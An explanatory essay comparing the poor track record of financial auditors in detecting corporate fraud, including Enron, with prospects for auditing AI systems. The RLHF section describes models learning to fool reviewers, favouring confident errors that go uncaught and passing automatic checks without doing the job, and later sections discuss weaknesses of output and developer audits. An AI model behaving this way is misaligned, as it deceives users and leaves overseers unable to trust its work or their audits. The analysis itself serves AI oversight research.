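# What the detection record of corporate financial fraud suggests about audit-based warnings for AI

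## Financial audits, fraud, and AI systems trained on human approval

An external audit is a yearly examination of a company's accounts by an outside firm, which gives an opinion on whether the accounts are materially correct. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. AI developers face a similar problem. They train their systems partly on people's ratings of the systems' answers, but the raters cannot verify everything, so a system can end up producing answers that look better than they are. Some people hope that careful audits would reveal this before it led to serious harm. Corporate fraud provides a long record of how well professional examiners detect deception. That record seems discouraging, since frauds as large as Enron and Wirecard passed audits for years, but how much it applies to AI depends on what auditors do and what AI training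 rewards.

### A year's audit

A public company's management writes its accounts. US law requires the company to submit its annual accounts to independent auditors, whose written opinion goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Deloitte's accounting site IAS Plus. Quarterly accounts get only a high-level review, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Introduction to Audit*.

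The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, describes in its *Fraud Risk Resources* the steps auditors take to assess the risk of fraud. Before taking on a client, the audit firm considers whether the managers lack integrity. The audit team then discusses where the accounts could be wrong, looks for odd patterns in revenue, and questions management, the board's audit committee and the company's internal audit department, which checks the company's records and controls.

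An auditor's risk assessment determines how thorough the audit is. Under the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the chance of a wrong opinion depends on the chance that the accounts contain a serious misstatement and the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. Textbooks usually multiply the two. Suppose an auditor will accept an overall risk of 5%. If she puts the chance of a serious misstatement at 50%, her procedures can miss no more than one such misstatement in ten. If she puts it at 10%, they can miss up to half. A manager who makes a company look low-risk can therefore get it a lighter audit.

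Auditors then do their testing, mostly on samples, because a large company records far more transactions than anyone could examine. *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), issued by the UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection and, when they test individual amounts, to project the errors they find onto the whole population. Auditors can also weight the selection towards large amounts, since a fifth of the items may make up nine tenths of the value.

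A sample can mislead an auditor in two ways. The first is sampling risk, which is the chance that the selected items differ from the rest. If 100 of a company's 10,000 invoices are false, a random sample of 60 misses all of them about 55% of the time; if only three are false, it misses them about 98% of the time. A larger sample reduces this risk but not the second, non-sampling risk, which covers every other way of reaching a wrong conclusion, including when the auditor examines a false invoice and accepts it as genuine.

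Confirmations address part of that second risk by going around the company. The auditor writes directly to a bank to ask what the company has on deposit, or to a customer to ask what it owes, and receives the answer directly. US auditors have had to confirm receivables (money that customers owe) since 1939, as the PCAOB (2023) recounts. The profession adopted the rule in response to the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, which had reported fictitious inventories and receivables that its auditors missed, having used other procedures. For fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025 the PCAOB added a requirement for cash held by third parties: the auditor must confirm it or get equivalent evidence straight from a knowledgeable outside source. The PCAOB also ruled that a request which asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees is not enough evidence on its own. (Silence could mean agreement,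 or an unopened letter.)

At the end of an audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly "in all material respects". IFAC counts a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Its nature can matter as well as its amount, so a small hidden payment to a director might be material where a much larger error in office costs would not be. Auditors have no duty to find immaterial misstatements.

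An auditor's opinion provides reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. It stops short of certainty partly because readers want it within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price, and no auditor could investigate every figure as if it were fraudulent until proven otherwise.

### What auditors owe the public on fraud

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards that more than 130 jurisdictions use. Its current fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), or ISA 240, defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. Only intention distinguishes fraud from error. The standard covers both theft of a company's assets and financial statement fraud, which is deliberate misstatement of the published accounts. Financial statement fraud matters most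 for the comparison with AI.

Finding fraud is part of the auditor's job, within limits. The auditor must plan and perform the audit to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement due to fraud. US auditors have the same duty under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*. But the IAASB places primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud on management and the board, and accepts that even a properly conducted audit will miss some material misstatements. It also considers fraud harder to detect than error, and management fraud harder to detect than employee fraud, because managers can often alter the records or override the controls that would stop anyone else.

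IFAC notes that an auditor has no power of search, may not receive complete information, and is neither trained nor expected to be an expert in authenticating documents. IFAC therefore concludes that finding a fraud later does not by itself prove that the audit was bad. This is fair to auditors, but it also means that an audit can meet every standard and still give no warning.

Within those limits, the auditor's duties are fairly specific. She starts by presuming that revenue carries a risk of fraud. She tests journal entries for signs that management has overridden controls, however trustworthy management seems, and varies her procedures so that the company cannot predict them. If something suggests that a document is not authentic, she must investigate further. She also collects a written statement from management that it has disclosed any fraud it knows of, though this is weak evidence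 when the person signing it is committing the fraud.

The new requirements listed in the IAASB's fact sheet *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) include a duty to understand the company's whistleblower programme, if it has one. Such programmes collect tips, which are reports of suspected wrongdoing by people who learn of it, inside or outside the organisation. Auditors must also design their procedures without a bias towards evidence that supports management, and reconsider before the end of the audit whether their assessment of fraud risk still holds. Under the revision, the auditor's published report on a listed company must cover more about fraud.

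As of October 2026 the revised standard has not taken effect, so the historical record cannot show whether it works. The IAASB (2025) announced it in July 2025 for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, and encouraged countries to adopt it earlier. The UK version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240* as revised in March 2026, has the same start date, as does the matching standard from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB (2025). For a company whose financial year follows the calendar, the new rules will first apply to the 2027 accounts, with an opinion in 2028. The PCAOB has a separate project to revise its own fraud standard. The basic duty is older than the revision. IFAC's standard for audits of periods from December 2009 onwards already required reasonable assurance about fraud as well as error.

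### How ratings become a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful, so developers train it further. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a reviewer picks the better one. A reviewer is a person, or an AI judge standing in for a person, whose rating helps to train the system.
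2. Developers collect many such choices and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It assigns each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

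This loop contains no separate measure of whether an answer is true. Truth affects the score only to the extent that reviewers notice it.

Suppose a reviewer has five minutes to compare two summaries of a forty-page lease. One is crisp and confident and gives the notice period as one month. The other gives it as three months, but adds that two clauses seem to conflict and that the tenant should check. Three months is correct, but the reviewer never reaches the clause on page 31 that settles it, and prefers the crisp summary. Nobody has lied, and the reviewer has done a reasonable job in the time available, but the training data now contains one more example in which a reviewer preferred a confident mistake to a careful, correct answer.

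A single bad rating does little harm, and across many thousands of comparisons, reviewers' random mistakes mostly cancel out. Consistent mistakes do more damage. If reviewers tend to favour confident answers, or rarely catch errors deep in a long document, the reward model learns to score answers the same way, and the algorithm then pushes the language model towards answers that benefit from these habits. Developers also train on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a system can similarly learn to pass the check without doing the job. These outcomes are not inevitable, since a good answer is often the easiest way to please a competent reviewer, but training can reward answers that only look good.

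The result is evaluator-fooling, which means producing outputs that reviewers rate as good although a fully informed judge would not, whether or not the system intends it. Fraud, by contrast, requires intent. But like fraud, and unlike honest error, evaluator-fooling tends to concentrate where checking is weak. A careless bookkeeper's mistakes fall anywhere in the ledger, including where an auditor is likely to look, whereas training on ratings tends to remove the errors that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. The IAASB cautions auditors that procedures that are effective for detecting error may not be effective for detecting fraud. That caution plausibly applies to a system trained this way even if it has no intentions.

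### Output audits and developer audits

"Auditing AI" can mean two rather different activities, and the fraud comparison fits one of them much better than the other.

An output audit is a slower, more expert re-check of a sample of an AI system's outputs, meant to find what ordinary reviewers missed. In the lease example, a property lawyer might spend an afternoon on each of fifty summaries. This resembles an auditor pulling invoices in a financial audit, and it has the same two weaknesses. The lawyer may draw fifty sound summaries and miss a rare bad one, or she may read a bad one and find it convincing. The second is more worrying because training has favoured outputs that convince people. Unlike a company committing fraud, the developer who orders an output audit will usually want to know the answer, and the audit can fail even when everyone at the company acts in good faith.

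In a developer audit, an outside body examines an AI company's safety claims and practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a full system of such audits for the most advanced developers. Outside experts would verify a company's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, which could include model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The comparison with fraud is close for developer audits because the auditor faces executives who have money and reputation at stake and control much of the evidence.

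Brundage and colleagues grade these audits into four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They put the best practice as of January 2026 at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judge the third and fourth not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A first-level audit of a developer offers less than a financial audit, in which the auditor has a duty to seek reasonable assurance against fraud by management, even if that effort often falls short in practice.

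The arrangements around AI audits are also weaker than those around financial audits. Developers who give outsiders access to non-public information typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment. Company accounts describe a year that has ended, whereas an AI system keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they therefore want continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits.

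### The question and three answers

An audit-based warning is an alarm raised by an output audit or a developer audit early enough to act on. The question is what the fraud record implies about whether audits would produce such warnings if an AI system learned to fool its reviewers.

Pessimists expect AI audits to miss cases where a system fools its human reviewers. They argue that the auditors would share many of the reviewers' blind spots, and they point out that financial auditors, despite long training and legal duties, have accepted false evidence for years at a time.

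Defenders of financial auditing object that fraud statistics understate what audits do. Outside auditors expose only a small share of known frauds, but that figure leaves out the misstatements auditors caught before publication and the frauds managers never attempted because they expected an audit.

Others accept that audits have a poor record of detecting corporate fraud but deny that this record applies to AI, because they think an AI system is easier to audit than a company. An examiner can copy a model, give it the same request thousands of times and inspect its internal computations, none of which an auditor can do with a finance director.

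## Who exposes corporate fraud, and how much is never exposed

Pessimists about AI audits and defenders of financial auditing argue over the same figures on who exposes corporate fraud. Most of these figures count only exposed frauds, so they show who tends to expose fraud first but not how much fraud is never exposed. Estimating the unexposed amount takes a different kind of study.

### Large US companies, 1996 to 2004

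The best-known figures come from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The three finance professors tried to identify who first exposed each large corporate fraud that came to light in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They started from class actions, lawsuits filed on behalf of a company's shareholders. Specialist law firms file these almost automatically when a share price drops, so a serious fraud at a large company is very unlikely to surface without one. The bigger problem with using these suits to find fraud is that many have no merit.

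Dyck and colleagues therefore filtered the suits heavily. Of 2,171, they kept the 501 against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that had settled for less than $3 million (earlier researchers treated small settlements as a sign of a weak case), and several types of case in which someone other than management had started the wrongdoing. That left 230. They read these and removed 14 in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made the optimistic statement it was sued over. The final 216 include Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth.

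All of these are alleged frauds. The companies settled, almost always without admitting wrongdoing, and some may have been grossly negligent or mistaken. This matters less than it may seem for a comparison with AI, because an AI can also fool an evaluator without intending to.

The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who set each scandal in motion. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. They credit Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it. A law student and at least one of the professors classified each case independently, and a year later the professors reclassified them all without looking at the earlier results. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the supposed moment of exposure. Short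 sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reasons to stay hidden, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the news broke.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem, mostly after a change of managers or during a financial crisis. The other 152 break down as follows:

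| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Share analysts | about 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators (such as the aviation or drug authorities) | 13% |
| External auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, who are expected to detect fraud, together exposed less than a fifth of the cases. Employees probably exposed more than the 17% attributed to them, because they may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts who got credit for other cases.

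Auditors have less excuse for missing a fraud than short sellers who work from public filings. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors and employees were the only two groups that relied mostly on private information from inside the company, yet auditors exposed fewer frauds than employees did. Money may be part of the reason. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of auditors who had a fraudulent client and did not expose it. Only about 16 auditors exposed a fraud, and some of the gap may come from auditors who resigned, since resigning is one way of exposing a fraud. But these figures could still discourage an auditor who is worried about her firm's income.

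Of the employees who gave their names when they exposed a fraud, 82% said that as a result they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Employees' lead in the table therefore does not mean that most who know about a fraud report it. There may simply be many more of them in a position to know.

The 10.5% figure for auditors is an average over two quite different periods. In July 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned audit firms from selling consulting work to the companies they audit. It also gave independent directors, rather than management, the power to hire and fire the auditor. Auditors exposed 6% of the cases before the Act and 24% afterwards. The SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%, while employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. It is hard to say what caused the change, because several reforms arrived at once and auditors had just watched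 Arthur Andersen, Enron's audit firm, collapse. The later period is also short, so it is hard to say whether the change lasted. Still, quoting 10% as the record of auditing in general leaves out that the rate after the Act was more than twice as high.

### Cases from fraud examiners

More recent figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

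Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, internal audit 15%, routine review by managers 13% and external audits about 2%. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds, somewhat more than the 17% that employees exposed at large US companies two decades earlier. In ACFE's table of losses, which covers fewer cases, tips exposed 341 frauds, internal audit 162 and external audits 37.

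The 2% figure for external auditors is weak evidence about the kind of fraud that matters here, because about 90% of the cases involve an employee stealing or misusing the organisation's resources and only 6% involve financial statement fraud. The median loss is $104,000. At a large company, a theft of that size would usually be immaterial, so the external auditor would have no duty to detect it. If a warehouse manager at a multinational sells $100,000 of stock on the side and a colleague reports him, ACFE counts the case as detected by a tip, even though the external auditor was not expected to find it.

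ACFE's survey probably also misses some of auditors' successes. Examiners submit cases they investigated themselves, so a fraud enters the data only after someone has become suspicious enough to involve an examiner. If an external auditor questions an odd revenue entry in the draft accounts and the finance director quietly reverses it, most likely nobody will call an examiner and the case will never appear in the survey. ACFE acknowledges that its cases do not represent all occupational fraud.

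The survey's figures on duration are more useful. The median financial statement fraud lasted 24 months before detection, compared with 12 months for all cases together. A company with yearly audits would normally complete at least one audit in those 24 months. Seniority also seems to help people conceal fraud for longer. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, against 8 months for ordinary employees. This fits the IAASB's view that management fraud is harder to detect, although executives also commit different kinds of fraud from their staff. All of these durations come from frauds that were eventually detected, so the medians exclude any that remain undetected.

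### Why a share of exposed frauds is not a hit rate

The 10% and 2% figures in the studies above are auditors' share of the frauds that anyone exposed. They are not auditors' hit rate, which is the number of frauds auditors find divided by the number they had a chance to find.

Auditors who stop most frauds before publication can leave the same public record as auditors who stop none. In one hypothetical country, managers at 100 companies start to falsify their accounts. Auditors notice 60 of the frauds in draft, and the companies correct them before publication. The other 40 companies publish false accounts, and ten of these frauds later come to light, one of them through an auditor. In a second country, managers at only 40 companies try it, and auditors notice nothing in draft, so all 40 publish false accounts. Again, ten frauds come to light, one through an auditor.

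The public record is the same in both countries, with auditors exposing 10% of the known frauds in each. But auditors caught 61 out of 100 frauds in the first country and only one out of 40 in the second. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their data leave out frauds that nobody ever catches and frauds caught early enough to stay private. The data also don't measure how many frauds never happen because a manager fears getting caught.

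The auditors' share also depends on how quickly other people act, because only the first to expose a fraud is counted. If a newspaper breaks the story in January, the figures are the same whether the auditor would have found the fraud in March or never. If journalists exposed fewer frauds, the auditors' share would rise even if audits did not improve.

To judge whether output audits would provide a warning about an AI system, we need to know what share of corporate frauds audits catch. That first requires some idea of how much fraud is never exposed.

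### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen revealed

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gives a reasonable estimate of how much fraud normally stays hidden, based on the sudden scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's clients after Enron collapsed. In 2001 Andersen was Enron's auditor and one of the five largest audit firms, auditing about a fifth of large US public companies. After the collapse, its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the books they took over. Those clients were also an obvious place for journalists and short sellers to look for the next scandal.

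They begin with a basic rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

Nobody can directly observe the proportion of companies that commit fraud. It equals the proportion that commit fraud and get caught, divided by the detection likelihood, which is the share of all frauds that anyone ever exposes. The proportion caught is a matter of public record, so an estimate of the detection likelihood gives an estimate of all fraud, including hidden fraud.

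To get one, the researchers make two assumptions:

1. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients committed fraud at the same rate as other companies. Call this rate *f*.
2. After the collapse, the extra scrutiny exposed every existing fraud among Andersen's former clients.

Under these assumptions, the proportion of former Andersen clients caught is *f*. Among other companies, only the usual fraction *d* of frauds is detected, so the proportion caught is *d* × *f*. Dividing the second proportion by the first cancels the unknown *f* and leaves *d*, the detection likelihood.

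The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had started by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because the misconduct was already under way and nobody had expected Andersen to fall, managers could not have held back from it in anticipation of the scrutiny. The researchers measured misconduct in four ways, and the counts below are calculated from the totals and ratios they report.

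| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors helped to expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrections of past accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

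On every measure, misconduct surfaced about two to three times as often among former Andersen clients. The researchers trust the first two rows most, because these cover the sort of misconduct that a suspicious new auditor is likely to find. Class actions also cover misconduct such as hidden price-fixing, which an auditor might easily miss even when paying extra attention to the accounts. Combining the first two rows gives a best estimate of 0.33 for the detection likelihood (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two frauds in three stay hidden.

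### How far to trust the estimate

The second assumption is almost certainly false, since some frauds must have gone undetected even under this scrutiny. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds among Andersen's former clients, the true detection likelihood would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.27. The Enron and WorldCom scandals also made people look harder at companies that had never used Andersen, so a larger share of the comparison group's frauds was probably exposed than in normal times. Both problems make 0.33 too high an estimate of ordinary detection, which is why Dyck and colleagues call it an upper bound.

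This estimate is an upper bound only if Andersen's clients committed fraud no more often than other companies. If they had committed it one and a half times as often, the same data would imply a detection likelihood of up to 0.5. Enron was an Andersen client, so it is natural to doubt the assumption. The researchers tested it by comparing the two groups in 1998–2000 on eight measures, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. Four of the measures are weak evidence because they count only misconduct that came to light, and a lax auditor would help keep that number down. The other four use scores that predict manipulation from patterns in a company's published figures, which is better evidence, though the scores are only rough predictors.

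The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special attention to Andersen's former clients should have faded. If those companies were simply more dishonest, they should still have stood out. They did not stand out in SEC enforcement (a ratio of 0.98) or corrected accounts (1.12). The ratio for class actions was 0.63, which is statistically compatible with no difference but does not rule one out.

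Auditors exposed only seven frauds at former Andersen clients, so the ratio in the first row is sensitive to small changes. If two of the seven had surfaced at other companies instead, the ratio would have been 0.47 rather than 0.29. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises it to 0.59. The estimate from corrected accounts is much more stable, staying between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region the researchers leave out. But corrected accounts are also the least direct measure of fraud, since a company can misapply an accounting rule without meaning to deceive anyone.

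The claim that most fraud at large US companies went undetected in this period seems fairly solid, but the exact figure of one third is less certain. The finding covers the years before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect, and the researchers do not claim to know whether the Act changed the detection rate.

### From frauds caught to frauds committed

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large US companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. About a third of such frauds are detected, so an estimated 10% of large companies (3.39% / 0.33) were committing securities fraud in any given year, counting undetected cases. The confidence interval for this estimate is 7% to 14%.

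This calculation applies the detection likelihood for accounting misconduct to securities fraud in general. Using the ratio for class actions themselves, 0.47, gives about 7%. Other methods mostly give higher figures. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which finance chiefs thought that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and statistical models that estimate that 10% to 18% of companies engage in accounting manipulation or misconduct. One model estimates that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts in some way and that only 6% of the manipulation is ever detected, but its definition of manipulation must include much milder behaviour.

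An estimate of total fraud allows a rough estimate of the share that auditors expose. In the whistleblower study, auditors exposed about 16 of the 216 known frauds, or 7%. If known frauds are a third of the total, auditors publicly exposed about 2.5% of all frauds. The Andersen study uses a broader definition, which also counts cases in which an auditor's qualified opinion (one that expresses reservations about the accounts) led an analyst or the company itself to reveal the fraud. By that definition, 0.81% of large companies were committing a fraud that auditors later helped to expose, while 10% were committing fraud of any kind, which suggests that auditors helped to expose about 8% of frauds. These calculations mix data sets with different definitions, so only their order of magnitude means much.

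Even the 8% figure counts only frauds that auditors made public, and leaves out any they stopped while the accounts were still in draft. A similar omission could matter a great deal for AI. If a developer's output audit finds that a model has learned to write convincing but wrong summaries, and the developer retrains the model before release, the audit has served its purpose even if nobody outside the company hears about it.

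### A few frauds account for most of the money

All of these rates count Enron and a modest overstatement at a regional bank equally, though some frauds do far more harm than others. In the whistleblower study, the median case led to $34 million in settlements and fines, but the mean was $198 million. If that mean covers all 216 cases, the total is about $43 billion, and two companies, Cendant ($9.7 billion) and Enron ($7.4 billion), account for 40% of it. Penalties are an imperfect measure of harm because they depend partly on what a company and its insurers can pay, but ACFE's estimates of actual losses show the same pattern. The median loss from financial statement fraud was $1 million and the mean was $13.9 million, even after ACFE capped the most extreme values.

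The evidence suggests that auditors are less likely to expose large frauds than small ones. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each case by its penalties, the auditors' share of exposed frauds fell from 10.5% to 7%, while the media's rose from 13% to 24%. They had capped the largest tenth of the penalties, so Enron and Cendant alone do not account for this result. Journalists have more to gain from exposing a famous company than an obscure one, which probably explains much of the difference.

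Dyck and colleagues doubt that undetected frauds are mostly trivial. Drawing on other researchers' work, they estimate that a fraud costs shareholders about 25% of the company's value if it comes to light and about 11% if it does not. Undetected fraud is costly partly because covering it up is expensive. The Japanese company Olympus, for instance, spent some $300 million on bad acquisitions to hide an old loss. With two frauds in three undetected, hidden fraud would account for nearly half of the total cost. The 11% is uncertain because it rests on the poor share returns of companies whose accounts merely looked manipulated, but if the true figure were half that, hidden fraud would still account for about 30% of the total.

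## How Enron, Wirecard and HealthSouth passed their audits

Enron, Wirecard and HealthSouth each published false accounts for years, with clean opinions from a major audit firm. The three cases show how a large fraud can get past an auditor, but not how often this happens, since people remember these companies because their audits failed. The three auditors went wrong in quite different ways.

### Enron: risks that Andersen knew about

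Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh largest public company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Many of its false figures came from outside entities that it used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. The rules of the time allowed this only if an independent investor controlled the entity and put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets, which had to stay at risk. Powers, Troubh and Winokur, who investigated Enron for its board, found in *Report of Investigation* (2002) that some of the entities failed these conditions.

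One of them was Chewco. In 1997 Enron needed a new partner for an investment fund called JEDI to keep the fund's debt off its own balance sheet. It could not find an outside investor, so an Enron employee, Michael Kopper, set up Chewco to buy the stake. Barclays lent Chewco's owners $11.4 million, which Enron treated as the independent equity. But Barclays wanted $6.6 million in cash as security, which came from JEDI. Money secured by the fund's own cash is not at risk, so Chewco failed the 3% test from the start. When Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and a similar entity in November 2001, its reported debt rose by between $561 million and $711 million for each year from 1997 to 2000.

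The Raptors, four entities that Enron created in 2000, did more to inflate its profits. Enron owned volatile stakes in energy and technology companies and wanted to avoid reporting losses on them. Normally a company in this position pays an outsider to bear the losses. Enron instead funded the Raptors, mainly with its own shares, and they promised to cover any losses on the stakes. If a stake lost $100 million, a Raptor owed Enron $100 million, and Enron recorded that as a gain, which offset the loss in its reported profit. But the Raptor had little to pay with except Enron's shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself.

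The Raptors accounted for more than 80% of Enron's pre-tax earnings in the second half of 2000. Powers and colleagues believe such deals inflated earnings by almost $1 billion over the five quarters to September 2001. The arrangement collapsed when the value of the stakes and Enron's share price fell at the same time.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had seen most of this. Before Enron entered into the Raptor deals, Andersen's audit team went through their structure with Michael Lowther, the partner who had to give the audit a second approval, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Michael Lowther, CPA* (2008). Andersen had also advised on the accounting, so it was auditing methods it had helped devise. According to Enron's records, the company paid Andersen $5.7 million, on top of the normal audit fees, for work on Chewco and on the LJM partnerships, which Enron's finance chief, Andrew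 Fastow, ran and which did business with Enron.

Andersen rated Enron a maximum-risk client in its yearly risk analyses for 1999 and 2000, and recorded "highly aggressive accounting" in its fraud questionnaires. In February 1999 David Duncan, who led the audit, briefed the board's audit committee on nine accounting practices he had rated high-risk. He wrote in a handwritten note, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". Andersen did not ask Enron to change anything, and no director objected or sought a second opinion, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

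Two years later, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the size of his partnerships' deals with Enron, and trading profits that one partner described in an e-mail about the meeting as "intelligent gambling". They decided that Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk. About a week later, Duncan told the audit committee that Enron would get an unqualified opinion.

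Andersen also overruled its own doubters. Carl Bass, a member of the group that advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions, had objected to Enron's methods since 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. By late 2000, two of the Raptors could no longer cover the losses they had promised to cover, and Enron wanted to make up the shortfall from the two healthier ones. Bass and a colleague advised against it, but Duncan's team disregarded them, according to trial testimony in Fox News' *Andersen partner Duncan pushed the rules*, and Enron avoided a large charge against its profits. In 2001, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen removed him from Enron work. But the Texas accountancy board later revoked Bass's licence over his own work on Enron audits, as the Associated Press reported in *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds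 Over Enron*.

Enron's "prepay" deals are perhaps the clearest example of Andersen seeing a problem and letting it pass. These were bank loans disguised as advance payments for goods, and they brought in more than $5 billion between 1997 and September 2001. In the 1999 and 2000 audits, Andersen's team told Enron to disclose more about them, and Duncan suggested wording that another Andersen client had used. Enron's managers refused, but Andersen still concluded that the accounts were acceptable.

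Enron did hide some things from its auditor. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had not known about Chewco's cash security, and Powers and colleagues could not confirm or disprove this. One of Fastow's partnerships put $30 million into each Raptor as the independent equity, but secret side agreements guaranteed that it would get its money back with a profit before the Raptor insured anything. The SEC thinks Andersen should still have become suspicious, because the partnership received $41 million from each Raptor shortly after signing. To enable three of these payments, Enron bought protection against a fall in its own share price and then gave it up early, which made no economic sense. Lowther settled the case without admitting or denying these findings.

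It is hard to say how much Enron's fees influenced Andersen's judgement. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than the audit. The fees were an obvious motive, but the partners may also have persuaded themselves that the accounting was defensible. Andersen's criminal conviction does not settle the matter, since it concerned the shredding of documents. The Supreme Court also overturned it in 2005 because the jury instructions had not required proof that Andersen knew its actions were wrong, as Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*.

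### Sherron Watkins and the people who exposed Enron

Sherron Watkins, an accountant who had spent eight years at Andersen before joining Enron, is often called the Enron whistleblower. In August 2001, shortly after Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned, she sent an anonymous one-page letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. She questioned the Raptors in particular and feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She then identified herself, met Lay for about an hour and gave him a longer version of the letter. She also told a friend at Andersen about her concerns.

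Lay asked Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to look into Watkins's concerns, although it had worked on some of the deals in question. Enron and the lawyers agreed not to question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual deals in detail. Apart from Watkins, the lawyers interviewed only senior people at Enron and Andersen, most of whom had a stake in the outcome. On 15 October the firm reported that the facts did not justify a wider independent investigation. The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both connected with one of Fastow's partnerships.

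Watkins was right about several of the main problems, though she got some of the facts wrong. Her letter did not expose Enron, because the public learned of it only in January 2002, after the bankruptcy. It may have put some pressure on Andersen, which received a copy before Enron wound up the Raptors in September 2001. But Powers and colleagues attribute the winding-up to the falling value of Enron's investments, and all the Raptor deals except the termination were complete by the time she wrote.

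Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, had complained internally before Watkins did. He says he told Skilling in March 2000 that his boss, Fastow, was pressing him to agree to deals that were bad for Enron. Skilling remembers the conversation as being about McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to a job that had nothing to do with the partnerships, and neither he nor Skilling took the matter to the board.

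The early public doubts about Enron came from people who had studied its published accounts. In September 2000 the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* ran an article pointing out that energy traders were reporting large profits they had not yet received in cash. Dyck and colleagues credit this article with setting the scandal in motion. The short seller Jim Chanos later told Congress that it led him to read Enron's filings, and he began betting against the company's shares that November. He also alerted Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*, who questioned Enron's opaque accounts in March 2001.

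In October 2001, the press reported more about Fastow's partnerships. The board had not asked Fastow how much he had made from them until then, and the answer was more than $30 million. The false accounts began with the 1997 figures, so they had lasted about four years and passed four yearly audits.

Enron is therefore a poor example of an insider's tip exposing a fraud. Two insiders warned the company's leaders, but neither warning stopped the fraud, while journalists and short sellers with much less information damaged Enron's reputation. Andersen had better information than either group of outsiders, so its failure had little to do with access.

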